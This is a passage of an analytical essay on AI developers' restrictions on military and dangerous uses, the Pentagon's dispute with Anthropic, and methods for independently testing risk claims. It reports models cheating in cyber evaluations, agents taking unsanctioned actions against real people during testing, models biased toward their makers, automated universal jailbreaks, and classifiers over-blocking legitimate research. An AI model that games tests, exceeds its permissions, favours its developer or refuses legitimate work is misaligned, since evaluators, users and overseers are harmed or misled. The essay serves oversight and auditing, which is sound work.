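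Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) noted that Google's chief executive had attended President Trump's inauguration a few weeks earlier. That is weak evidence of a political favour, since the heads of other technology companies were there too. Google's agreement with the Pentagon followed in July, and in December 2025 its Gemini became the first model on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for AI tools.

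None of the three companies argued that military use had become less dangerous. They could still have changed their minds in good faith, because a government they trust can do more good with a more capable model, and many people want democracies to have well-equipped armed forces. Each company changed its rule months before its largest contract, and there is no public evidence that the Pentagon demanded any of the changes.

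### The Pentagon's demand

In autumn 2025, while discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing and that surveillance law didn't account for what AI makes possible.

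On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might let someone sabotage or spy on military systems. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which can force a company to supply something the country needs. He told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns.

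Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal. Sam Altman said the deal reflected a ban on domestic mass surveillance and a requirement that humans remain responsible for the use of force. Amodei told his staff that OpenAI's safeguards were "safety theater", but he was not a neutral judge, because OpenAI had just won over his customer.

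Losing the contract cost Anthropic little. Spread over two years, $200 million is $25 million a quarter, or about 0.2% of the company's sales in the second quarter of 2026. Hegseth's order to contractors was a much bigger threat, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft all work for the Pentagon and almost half of Anthropic's revenue comes through them. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that Anthropic presented evidence of possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

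Anthropic knew about this danger when it refused, because Hegseth had threatened on 24 February to cut it off from everyone affiliated with the Pentagon. Its refusal is therefore some of the best evidence in this field that a developer will keep a restriction despite serious commercial risk. But even Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions in the negotiations, which shows how strong the pressure to loosen them was.

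### Is a supplier with restrictions a security risk?

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, made the government's case in a four-page memo, arguing that AI models are "acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) cites press reports in the court record that the contractor was Palantir and the operation was the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael later added that Anthropic had offered exceptions to its two bans only if officials called the company for permission in real time.

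Part of this worry is reasonable. Armed forces that plan around one model can't replace it quickly, and nobody wants to need a supplier's permission during a battle. Joel Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argued that a company may decline the government's business but creates operational uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses. There is also a democratic argument, which Hegseth made more harshly, that elected leaders rather than technology executives should decide how a country fights.

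The claim about sabotage is much weaker. Anthropic gave the California court unrebutted evidence that it can't access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The Pentagon and its cloud providers also test each new version before use. The government backed away from its claim about backdoors and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. Its remaining argument was that it couldn't trust Anthropic.

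The Pentagon didn't behave as if it feared sabotage, either. Before Hegseth called Anthropic's model a risk, he had considered forcing the company to supply it. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract, saying "I think we are very close here." The military also used Claude to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

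#### Two courts disagree

Hegseth had used two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on the older law, which covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. She found that Anthropic didn't fit this definition and that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticising the government's views. She added that the Pentagon remained free to buy AI from another supplier.

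On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority read the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 as covering anyone who might "manipulate" a product to deny its function, even with good intentions. Anthropic couldn't change a deployed model, but it shaped Claude's behaviour whenever it trained a new version, and the court thought the Pentagon couldn't be expected to use old versions forever.

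These readings can both be right because they concern different laws, but the courts also disagreed about why the government acted. Lin thought the government was punishing Anthropic for its speech, while the majority in Washington thought it was responding to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) calls the two findings inconsistent. It also asks whether a logistics company that refused to send staff into a war zone without enough protection would now be a supply chain risk.

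The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought the 2018 law applied only to deliberate subversion. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. Every developer trains its models, so on the majority's reading the government could probably call any developer a risk if it refused a contract term.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the court would agree, because it had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The designation under the 2018 law was still in force at the start of December.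 Contractors may have to report any use of Claude in their Pentagon work and stop it if told to, but it is less clear whether this applies to their ordinary office work.

The government has more power over Anthropic than an ordinary large customer, which can only take its business elsewhere if it dislikes a restriction. The government helps decide who gets the company's most capable cybersecurity tools, and in June it forced two of Anthropic's models offline.

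### Clauses for matching a careless rival

Competitors can push a developer's restrictions down without asking it to change them. The largest developers publish safety frameworks that set out what they will test for and which safeguards they will apply. Several of these frameworks allow the developer to do less if a competitor does less.

Under its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI may lower its own requirements if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened, conclude that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. It also promises to "keep our safeguards at a level more protective than the other AI developer".

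Google DeepMind took a similar position in its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025. It argued that some safeguards are worth much less to society unless the whole industry adopts them, and said its own adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether others did the same.

Anthropic's October 2024 policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a danger threshold without adequate protection, because Anthropic would then add little to the total risk. It promised to acknowledge the danger and press the US government to regulate. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. It now needs approval from its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust if it relies heavily on the argument that it adds little risk.

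Developers defend such clauses by arguing that unilateral limits lose them customers without making anyone safer. Anthropic went further in February, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace of development. The Frontier Model Forum's concession about obsolete safeguards supports the same view.

The invented example from the second section helps test this argument. The strict filter stops three more harmful requests than the lenient one, which saves society 3,000 units, but it also blocks 1,700 more legitimate requests, so society loses 1,700 units. Suppose a competitor releases an equally capable model with no filter. If more than about 43% of the blocked attackers switch to it, the strict filter saves less than 1,700 units and society is better off with the lenient one.

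But blocked researchers can also switch to the competitor's model, which reduces the harm of blocking them. If they switch at the same rate as attackers, the strict filter's benefit and harm shrink in proportion, and it is still better for society. The competitor's release justifies a looser filter only if attackers switch more readily than honest users. In either case, the release gives the developer a commercial reason to loosen the filter, because any paying customer who switches is a lost sale.

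Attackers may well switch to another company's model more readily than legitimate customers do. The platform in the chikungunya case passed requests to other companies' models when Claude refused, while a drug company with a signed contract and a long security review can't move so quickly. A developer that wants to use one of these clauses should have to show evidence of this, but OpenAI's version doesn't specifically require it.

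OpenAI's promise to stay more careful than a careless competitor keeps its restrictions from falling to zero, but it still lets the least careful developer determine how far everyone else's restrictions may fall. OpenAI would also judge for itself whether the competitor's model was comparable and whether the total risk had grown, while losing sales to that competitor. An outside evaluator could make both judgments instead. Anthropic's pause in November suggests that a developer can sometimes keep a limit that its competitors don't share, at least for six weeks.

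### Does OpenAI's framework guarantee anything?

Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, examined what the rest of OpenAI's document commits the company to. They first compared it with a list of 24 categories of AI risk compiled from earlier research. The framework prioritizes testing for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. By the researchers' count, it does not prioritize testing for 21 of the 24 categories.

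They then examined the clauses that govern three decision-makers: the chief executive (or someone he names), an internal group of senior staff that advises on safety, and a committee of the board. They classified each clause by how strongly it directs the decision-maker, according to whether it allows, encourages, discourages, requests, demands or refuses an action. Decision-makers can work around any clause except a demand or a refusal.

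The researchers found many requests and no demands in the framework. The chief executive appoints the advisory group and may reject its recommendations or make decisions without it. The one clause they classified as a refusal stops the group from blocking the chief executive. The board may reverse his decisions but isn't required to. The researchers concluded that the framework doesn't guarantee any particular safeguard.

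Some of their reasoning is too harsh. Part of their argument that the framework demands nothing is that it is only a PDF file, and no voluntary policy could pass that test. Many of the 24 categories, such as job losses and toxic content, are outside the framework's purpose, and OpenAI tests for some of the others elsewhere. The researchers also claim that the framework encourages the release of models with "medium" dangerous capabilities, but their evidence is that OpenAI dropped the term because it had played no part in its decisions. They also describe Altman as a co-leader of the board's safety committee, which he had left in September 2024.

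Their main finding doesn't depend on these points, because the framework lets the chief executive reject safety advice. California's law has made such documents more binding since January 2026, but a chief executive who overrules his safety advisers still complies with a framework that allows it.

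## How can outside experts test a developer's claim about risk?

A developer that calls its model too dangerous to release freely is claiming that the model can do something dangerous, that people couldn't easily do it with other tools, and that the restriction prevents enough harm to justify the trouble it causes. Some of these claims can be true while others are false. A model might be very good at virology but give an attacker little that a freely available model wouldn't. Another might help attackers a great deal but have safeguards that don't stop any of them.

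Outsiders can test each part separately, and no single method covers them all.

| Question | Method | What the method can't show |
|---|---|---|
| What can the model do? | Hidden benchmarks and simulated attacks | Whether a person could make use of the ability |
| How much does it add to other tools? | Trials with and without the model, repetition with cheaper models | How many people would try to cause harm |
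| Do the safeguards stop misuse? | Expert red-teaming | That an untried attack would fail |
| What do they cost legitimate users? | False-positive audits with real requests | Work that people gave up on before asking |
| Was a reported incident what the company says? | Blind review of redacted cases | Whether the company's records are complete |

The same questions apply to a developer that calls its model safe enough.

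### What can the model do?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule. Evaluators try to keep the questions secret, because a model that saw them in training could score well by remembering the answers. In biology, the best-known example is the Virology Capabilities Test from the nonprofit SecureBio, which has 322 questions about laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reported in May 2026 that leading experts averaged 22% on the portions they took, while the latest models scored 55 to 61%.

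Those scores are good evidence that models know a lot of practical virology, but much weaker evidence that they are dangerous. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, examined the biology tests of eight developers for the research group Epoch AI. Public benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Models had already reached top scores on nearly all of these benchmarks, so a high score no longer distinguished a dangerous model from a merely capable one. A low score would have been more informative, since a model that fails an easy test is unlikely to help much with a hard project.

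Ho and Berg could learn little about the other tests. In one trial, people who used only the internet scored 25%. Anthropic had set its threshold for significant extra risk at five times that score, or 125%, but hadn't explained whether a score could exceed 100%. Explaining that wouldn't have helped anyone build a weapon. Four of the eight developers (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had published no information about biology tests.

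Despite these complaints, Ho and Berg largely agreed with Anthropic's decision in May 2025 to add safeguards to Claude Opus 4. The tests neither showed nor ruled out that the model could help an amateur build a weapon. That uncertainty is a fair reason for a precaution, but a weaker one the longer the precaution lasts, because the developer has had more time to run a better test.

#### Britain tests Mythos Preview

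In cybersecurity, an evaluator can test a model by letting it attack a practice network. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, did this with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of AISI's expert-level hacking puzzles. No model could solve any of them before April 2025.

AISI also used a simulated company network called The Last Ones. A full takeover requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview couldn't complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial equipment.

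These results support Anthropic's claim that the model was unusually capable, and they come from a body that doesn't sell AI. But the practice networks had no defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, and the model started with access to the network. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems. It couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

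AISI's later post *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10, the same as the original Mythos Preview. Ten attempts are too few to rank the models precisely, because a model that succeeds 3 times in 10 could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The models that succeeded 3 and 6 times could therefore be equally capable. Still, GPT-5.5 was on general sale with safeguards, which weakens the idea that only Anthropic had a model this capable.

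AISI's tests can also understate or overstate a model's ability. Performance was still rising at the largest amount of computing AISI tried, so the model could probably do more than the tests showed. But AISI also reported in July that it had found models cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. Cheating can make a score too high, so someone has to read what the model did as well as count its successes.

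Testing can itself be dangerous. During one routine cyber evaluation, AISI's agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, and the institute has since tightened its security. An outside evaluator without a government's resources would need to show that it can contain such a model before testing it.

### How much does the model add in biology?

To measure uplift, researchers randomly divide people into two groups and give the model to only one group. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may be more skilled or more determined than those who don't.

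Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials in which people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had the internet and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans, and people with Claude Opus 4 scored much higher and made far fewer critical mistakes. In a 2024 laboratory pilot, Anthropic found no uplift among eight people doing basic procedures, but as the company acknowledged, that is too few people to show much in either direction.

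*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based tasks from about 5% to over 17%. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with AI scored about 28%, compared with 5% for those with only the internet. The study did not test hands-on lab work, such as keeping cells alive.

#### The largest laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a direct test of laboratory work that the nonprofit Active Site ran in summer 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Participants had to learn the steps for producing a virus, one common in gene therapy, from its genetic sequence. They got safety training but no instructions, and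 had to pick the right materials from a list that included useless ones.

The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only ordinary internet resources. Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%).

Too few people in either group succeeded for this result to show that AI was useless. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62 times the internet group's success rate, so AI could have done anything from cutting the success rate by three quarters to more than doubling it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling, from 6.6% to 13.2%, researchers would have needed about 320 people in each group. That is roughly four times as many as in Active Site's trial, which was already the largest of its kind.

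Partial progress is more informative here. The AI group got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. In the AI group, 68.8% kept cells alive, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose that analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison, which they had registered in advance.

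Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' notebooks and chat records for SecureBio and RAND. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* gives a new explanation for the result on one task, after many people had taken the study as proof that the need for hands-on skill protects us from amateurs. Participants had to choose DNA fragments from a bank of 17 and join them. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right fragments, but many of them had requested several and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used a combination and a method that could have worked, and 12 of those (41%) succeeded, which is a high rate for beginners.

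The models had often given wrong advice about which fragments to use. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. This suggests a new trial would find more uplift, but it doesn't replace one. The 29 participants who got the planning right may also have been the most careful, so giving everyone else the right answer might not have produced a 41% success rate.

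A trial of mid-2025 models can't settle whether Anthropic was right to block biology on Fable 5 a year later, but researchers could check by repeating it with three groups instead of two: one with the internet, one with the best model that anyone can download, and one with the restricted model. The second group matters because an attacker could use a downloadable model instead. RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that several downloadable models are quite comparable to the leading ones in biology, and that removing their safeguards is cheap and easy. If so, comparing the restricted model only with the internet would overstate what an attacker gains from Claude.

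Even a perfect trial wouldn't measure the chance of an attack, because an attacker also has to obtain materials, avoid detection and want to kill people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters thought a fivefold uplift in such a trial would correspond to a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. These forecasts are only informed opinion, but they suggest that risk may not rise in proportion to laboratory success.

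#### What has changed since Epoch AI's critique?

The Active Site trial partly addresses Ho and Berg's complaint that nobody was testing physical skills properly, but other parts of their critique still apply. Participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory, so the trial couldn't test whether an amateur could get access to one. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, which would make access to equipment and materials a more important barrier. Developers' own tests also remain hard to inspect, as the anonymous biologist complained about Fable 5.

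### Can a cheaper model do the same?

An outsider without access to a restricted model can still test the claim that it is special by trying to repeat its published results with other models. The security firm AISLE did this within days of the Mythos announcement. As Fort describes in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, the firm took flaws that Anthropic had showcased, isolated the relevant code, and asked small, cheap models to look for security problems in it.

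All eight models he tried found a serious flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. The smallest cost $0.11 per million tokens, while Anthropic charged at least $25 for Mythos Preview. The models' results differed sharply on a harder flaw in OpenBSD, and only one model worked out the full chain of errors.

Fort's original FreeBSD test did not show whether the models could tell flawed code from safe code, since a model that calls everything dangerous would get a perfect score. A reader gave one of the models the repaired code, and it still reported a flaw. Fort then ran both versions up to three times on seven models. They found the flaw in every run on the broken code, but they also reported a flaw in 13 of 19 runs on the repaired code. Fort published the correction and the full transcripts, which is more than most developers publish.

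Fort had also told the models where to look. In *Needles and haystacks*, Semgrep, another company that sells code-scanning tools, gave five models the entire OpenBSD file and a simple instruction to find the vulnerability. None of the eight tests per model produced a completely correct finding. Qwen 3.6-plus came closest, flagging the right function every time but making it the main finding only once. The instruction was crude, so a better system might have produced better results with the same models.

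Fort founded AISLE, which sells a system that finds and fixes flaws using whichever models work best. His conclusion that the system around the model matters more than the model is also AISLE's sales pitch. AISLE later used public security records to promote its own results in a comparison titled *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*. AISLE gains if people think Anthropic's model is replaceable, while Anthropic gains if they think the opposite, so each is likely to choose the test that suits it.

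The Decoder's headline, *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, went too far. Fort said he hadn't tested whether small models could find flaws in a whole program or turn them into attacks, and he thought Mythos was probably ahead on the hardest attacks. Those abilities worried Anthropic most. His evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that recognising a flaw in a suspicious piece of code no longer requires an exclusive model.

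A fairer comparison would give Mythos and a system of cheap models the same budget and the same unfamiliar programs, some with flaws and some already repaired. Testers would count real flaws found, false alarms and working attacks. They would have to repeat the test regularly, because a claim that no other tool can do something may stop being true within months. AISI estimated in 2026 that two leading downloadable models were only 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed ones in cybersecurity.

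### Do the safeguards work, and whom do they block?

Red-teaming means hiring people to break a safeguard before an attacker does. In a good test, they work from ordinary accounts with a list of harmful tasks and a fixed number of hours, and earn money for each success. Specialists then compare the answers they obtained with those from an unrestricted model, since a trick that gets past the safeguard may also make the model's answers worse.

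Red teams often get past developers' safeguards. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique for producing universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests, against the best-defended systems. It later tested a safeguard for downloadable protein models that removes dangerous data before training. The safeguard was effective and selective, but might not last if someone trained the model further.

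Failed attacks are harder to interpret than successful ones. If 300 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate is probably below 1%, by a standard statistical rule. But a safeguard with a 1% failure rate would still let through about 100 of 10,000 attempts. Real attackers also learn from their failures and share what works, so their attempts aren't independent.

A safeguard that blocked everything would defeat most red teams, so someone must also measure how often it blocks harmless requests. In August, Anthropic reported an 85% cut in biology blocks, but a biologist can't infer from that figure how likely her next question is to get through. To estimate this, auditors could collect, say, 400 real questions from laboratory scientists before anyone knew which ones the classifier would block, have independent biosafety specialists confirm that they were harmless, and send them through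 ordinary accounts. If the classifier blocked 40, the false-positive rate would be 10%, with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. Auditors should report the rate separately for each field, because an average can hide large differences, such as when a classifier blocks half of virology questions but no botany questions.

The number of requests a developer has blocked is nearly useless on its own. In the invented example from the second section, the strict filter stopped 9 harmful requests and 2,000 harmless ones. The developer could announce that it had blocked 2,009 requests on a dangerous subject, even though more than 99% of them were harmless.

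An audit like this misses scientists who have given up on the model. A short survey of former users would reach some of them.

### Was the incident what the company says?

A claim about an incident, such as one of Anthropic's five biology cases, depends partly on interpretation. To have the claim checked, the developer could give several specialists with no stake in the company the prompts and answers, with names, countries and institutions removed.

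The specialists should also receive comparison cases without knowing which are which. Suppose they read 20 files: 5 that the developer considers suspicious, 10 from ordinary research in the same fields and 5 that biosecurity officials agree are dangerous. Each specialist rates the danger of the science alone. If they rate the developer's cases about as dangerous as the ordinary ones, the suspicion must have come from something other than the science. The auditors could then reveal where the researchers work and ask for new ratings, which would show how much a military affiliation changes the specialists' judgment.

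Blind reviewers can't recover what the developer left out or establish intent. Removing details that identify a scientist may also remove details that explain the work. Someone with access to the original logs has to check that the redacted files match them.

### Can anyone check a claim that stays secret?

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), they named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They had told the US government first.

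Britain's cybersecurity agency also confirmed, after a briefing from the United States, that the discovery was new and valid, and that it concerned algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). Like the companies, the agency saw no immediate threat. An agency with its own cryptographers can judge such a claim, and it doesn't profit when people admire Anthropic's models.

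The agency's confirmation supports the claim that the weaknesses are real, but not any particular view about who should have access to the models that found them. The public also has to trust the agency, which belongs to an intelligence service with its own reasons to keep codebreaking methods secret. Because nobody named the algorithms, people had to guess what was at risk. Bloomingbit (2026) reported in *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* that Bitcoin's price fell sharply.

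Claims about biological risk are harder to confirm this way, because testing a claim about uplift requires a trial, while an expert can check a mathematical argument by reading it. But government scientists could read a developer's secret test questions, check the answers and confirm the scores. If a developer says it can't publish its evidence because doing so would be unsafe, it should be able to name a competent body that has seen the evidence.

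### Does the developer favour its partners?

None of these methods shows whether a developer treats its investors and customers better than other people. To find out, auditors need to compare users who have different ties to the developer but are otherwise as similar as possible.

#### A model from research on chatbots

In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) used a matched comparison to study whether AI models favour the companies that made them. They asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, using 25 kinds of question. Some were requests for a summary, and others were about whether to cancel a subscription or whether the company needed more regulation. Other AI models scored how favourable each answer was.

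They had to correct for two differences when testing whether Claude favours Anthropic. Anthropic's scandals might be milder than OpenAI's, so Claude could write about them more favourably without being partial. Claude might also write more favourably than Grok about every company, so comparing the two models on Anthropic's stories alone wouldn't be enough. Suppose Claude scores other companies' stories 0.2 points more favourably than other models do, and those models average 3.1 on Anthropic's stories. We would then expect Claude to average 3.3 on Anthropic's stories. If it averages 3.5, the extra 0.2 points are a sign of partiality.

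The researchers found strong evidence of partiality in models from four companies. On a scale where 1 is the largest possible bias towards the model's own company and 0 is none, xAI's models scored 0.15, DeepSeek's 0.08, Anthropic's 0.05 and OpenAI's 0.04. They found no such evidence for models from Google, Meta or Alibaba. Nobody would notice a bias of 0.05 in one conversation, but it could matter across hundreds of millions of conversations.

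They registered their method publicly before running the experiment, which limits the temptation to keep trying analyses until one gives the desired result. Registration also made their mistakes visible, such as a reversed scoring scale on two questions, which they disclosed and corrected. They checked whether the scoring models favoured their own makers and found no sign of it.

The study has limits. Some Claude models noticed that they might be in a test, which may have changed their behavior. The study included few stories about DeepSeek and Alibaba. The results also don't show why the bias exists, and a company could have caused it by accident, for instance by training on its employees' writing. Most importantly, Finke and Casper tested how models discuss the news, not whom their makers block, so their result isn't evidence that Anthropic gives its partners easier access. Their method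 would also work for testing that.

#### A test of block rates

Suppose auditors want to know whether a biology classifier is more lenient with a developer's commercial partners. They recruit pairs of laboratories that do similar work in the same country, with similar security and the same access tier. In each pair, one laboratory belongs to a company that invests in the developer, has a seat on its board or spends heavily on its products, and the other has no such tie. Both laboratories send the same harmless requests, in random order.

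Suppose also that the classifier blocks 30% of requests from unaffiliated laboratories and 20% from affiliated ones. If each side sent different requests, auditors would need about 294 per side for an 80% chance of detecting the gap. If both sides send the same requests, about 108 may be enough, because auditors can compare how the classifier treats the same request from each side. This figure assumes that the classifier blocks 12% of requests only for the unaffiliated laboratory and 2% only for the affiliated one. But ten requests from one laboratory are less informative than ten from different laboratories. If results within a pair of laboratories have a modest correlation of 0.1, auditors need about 205 requests. Twenty-one pairs would be enough if both laboratories in each pair sent the same ten requests.

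| Result for the same request | Number of requests |
|---|---|
| Blocked for both laboratories | 38 |
| Blocked only for the unaffiliated laboratory | 25 |
| Blocked only for the affiliated laboratory | 4 |
| Blocked for neither | 143 |
| Total | 210 |

In this invented result, the unaffiliated laboratories had 63 requests blocked (30%) and the affiliated ones had 42 (20%). Both groups got the same treatment on 181 requests, so the evidence about favouritism comes from the other 29. Of these, 25 were blocked only for the unaffiliated laboratories and 4 only for the affiliated ones. After allowing for similar results within pairs, the gap is 10 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3 to 17, and would be unlikely to arise by chance alone.

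The gap could still have explanations other than favouritism. The developer may have reviewed the partners' security more thoroughly, or a partner may have reported false positives and got them fixed. Auditors should ask for the settings on each account and the reasons for them, and check whether the gap appears in most pairs or comes from a single laboratory. If the developer knows which accounts belong to the audit, it could treat them more carefully, so the laboratories should use accounts they already have. Such a test might also break the developer's terms of service. Legal protection for good-faith research and auditing, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends, would help.

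#### A test of access decisions

Auditors could use a trusted access programme's records to compare acceptance rates and waiting times for applicants with and without commercial ties to the company. They would match the applicants by field, size, country and security. They can't send hundreds of fake applications instead, because that would deceive the company and delay real applicants.

A programme may have too few affiliated applicants for auditors to detect favouritism by comparing acceptance rates. If the developer accepted 80% of affiliated applicants and 60% of comparable unaffiliated ones, they would need about 82 of each to have a good chance of detecting the difference. With fewer, auditors would do better to remove the names from past applications and ask an independent panel to decide them again under the published rules. They could learn more from a few cases in which the panel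 would have rejected a partner the developer accepted, or accepted a rival it rejected, than from acceptance rates.

Neither test would detect a rule that treats all outsiders alike but favours the developer. Fable 5's hidden limit on AI research would have passed both tests, because it restricted partners and other outsiders equally but did not apply to Anthropic's own staff. Auditors should therefore include the developer's own teams as a third group.

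### What should a developer publish?

Outside experts can't run most of these tests unless the developer explains exactly what it is claiming. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) wrote a reporting standard, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. It covers benchmarks for chemical and biological risks and includes a three-page template. Developers who follow it explain why a test is relevant to a real threat, how they built and graded it, how hard they tried to get the best performance from the model, how well the model and a human comparison group did, and how the results led to the decision.

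STREAM deals mostly with what a model can do. A claim that justifies a restriction also needs evidence on the other questions in this section, so the minimum is somewhat longer:

- the exact claim, with the version of the model and the date, and whether the safeguards were on
- the number and type of tasks, who wrote and graded them, and at least one harmless sample
- the tools, computing budget and number of attempts the model had
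- results for people using the best freely available tools, including downloadable models
- every result with its margin of error, including those that weaken the claim
- the result that would have changed the decision, written down before the test
- how red teams attacked the safeguards, and how much effort each success took
- the share of harmless requests that the safeguards block, by field
- what the developer withheld, why, and which outside body has seen it

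Hardly any of this would help an attacker. For details that would, Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a redacted report and giving the full one to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. They also propose that findings expire automatically when the facts behind them change. An expiry date would suit restrictions especially well, because a developer that had to renew its evidence every six months couldn't keep a block in place just because nobody had reviewed it.

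## Who pays the testers, and what rules would make them independent?

Someone has to pay for the tests described in the previous section, and the developer has to give the testers access. Needing funding and access can make a nominally independent evaluator less independent.

### How an evaluator comes to depend on a developer

The most obvious tie between an evaluator and an AI developer is the fee. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) compare AI companies that choose and pay their own evaluators with the banks that paid credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. A bank that didn't get the top rating for a bundle of risky mortgages could take it to another agency, so agencies had a reason to be lenient. An evaluator that wants next year's contract has a similar reason.

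An evaluator that takes no fee may still depend on the developer, because only the developer can give it access to the models. Its reports depend on that access, and often its reputation and donations do too. The developer can exert pressure without making threats, since it can invite a different evaluator next time. If the developer also controls publication, even a well-funded and honest evaluator may be unable to tell the public what it found.

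People also move between developers and evaluators. Beth Barnes, who founded the evaluator METR, used to work at OpenAI, and an evaluator's staff may hope to move to a developer for a much higher salary. Former employees aren't always lenient, though. Daniel Kokotajlo, who sits on the board of the evaluator Apollo Research, left OpenAI in 2024 and risked losing his shares by refusing to promise not to criticise the company.

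Kalkar and colleagues also worry that evaluators and company staff share social circles and ideas about which AI risks matter. Shared beliefs could bias an evaluator of misuse restrictions towards strictness. Someone who has spent years worrying about engineered pandemics will look hard for dangerous answers that a classifier lets through, but may not think to count the vaccine researchers it blocks.

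### METR's staff inside Anthropic

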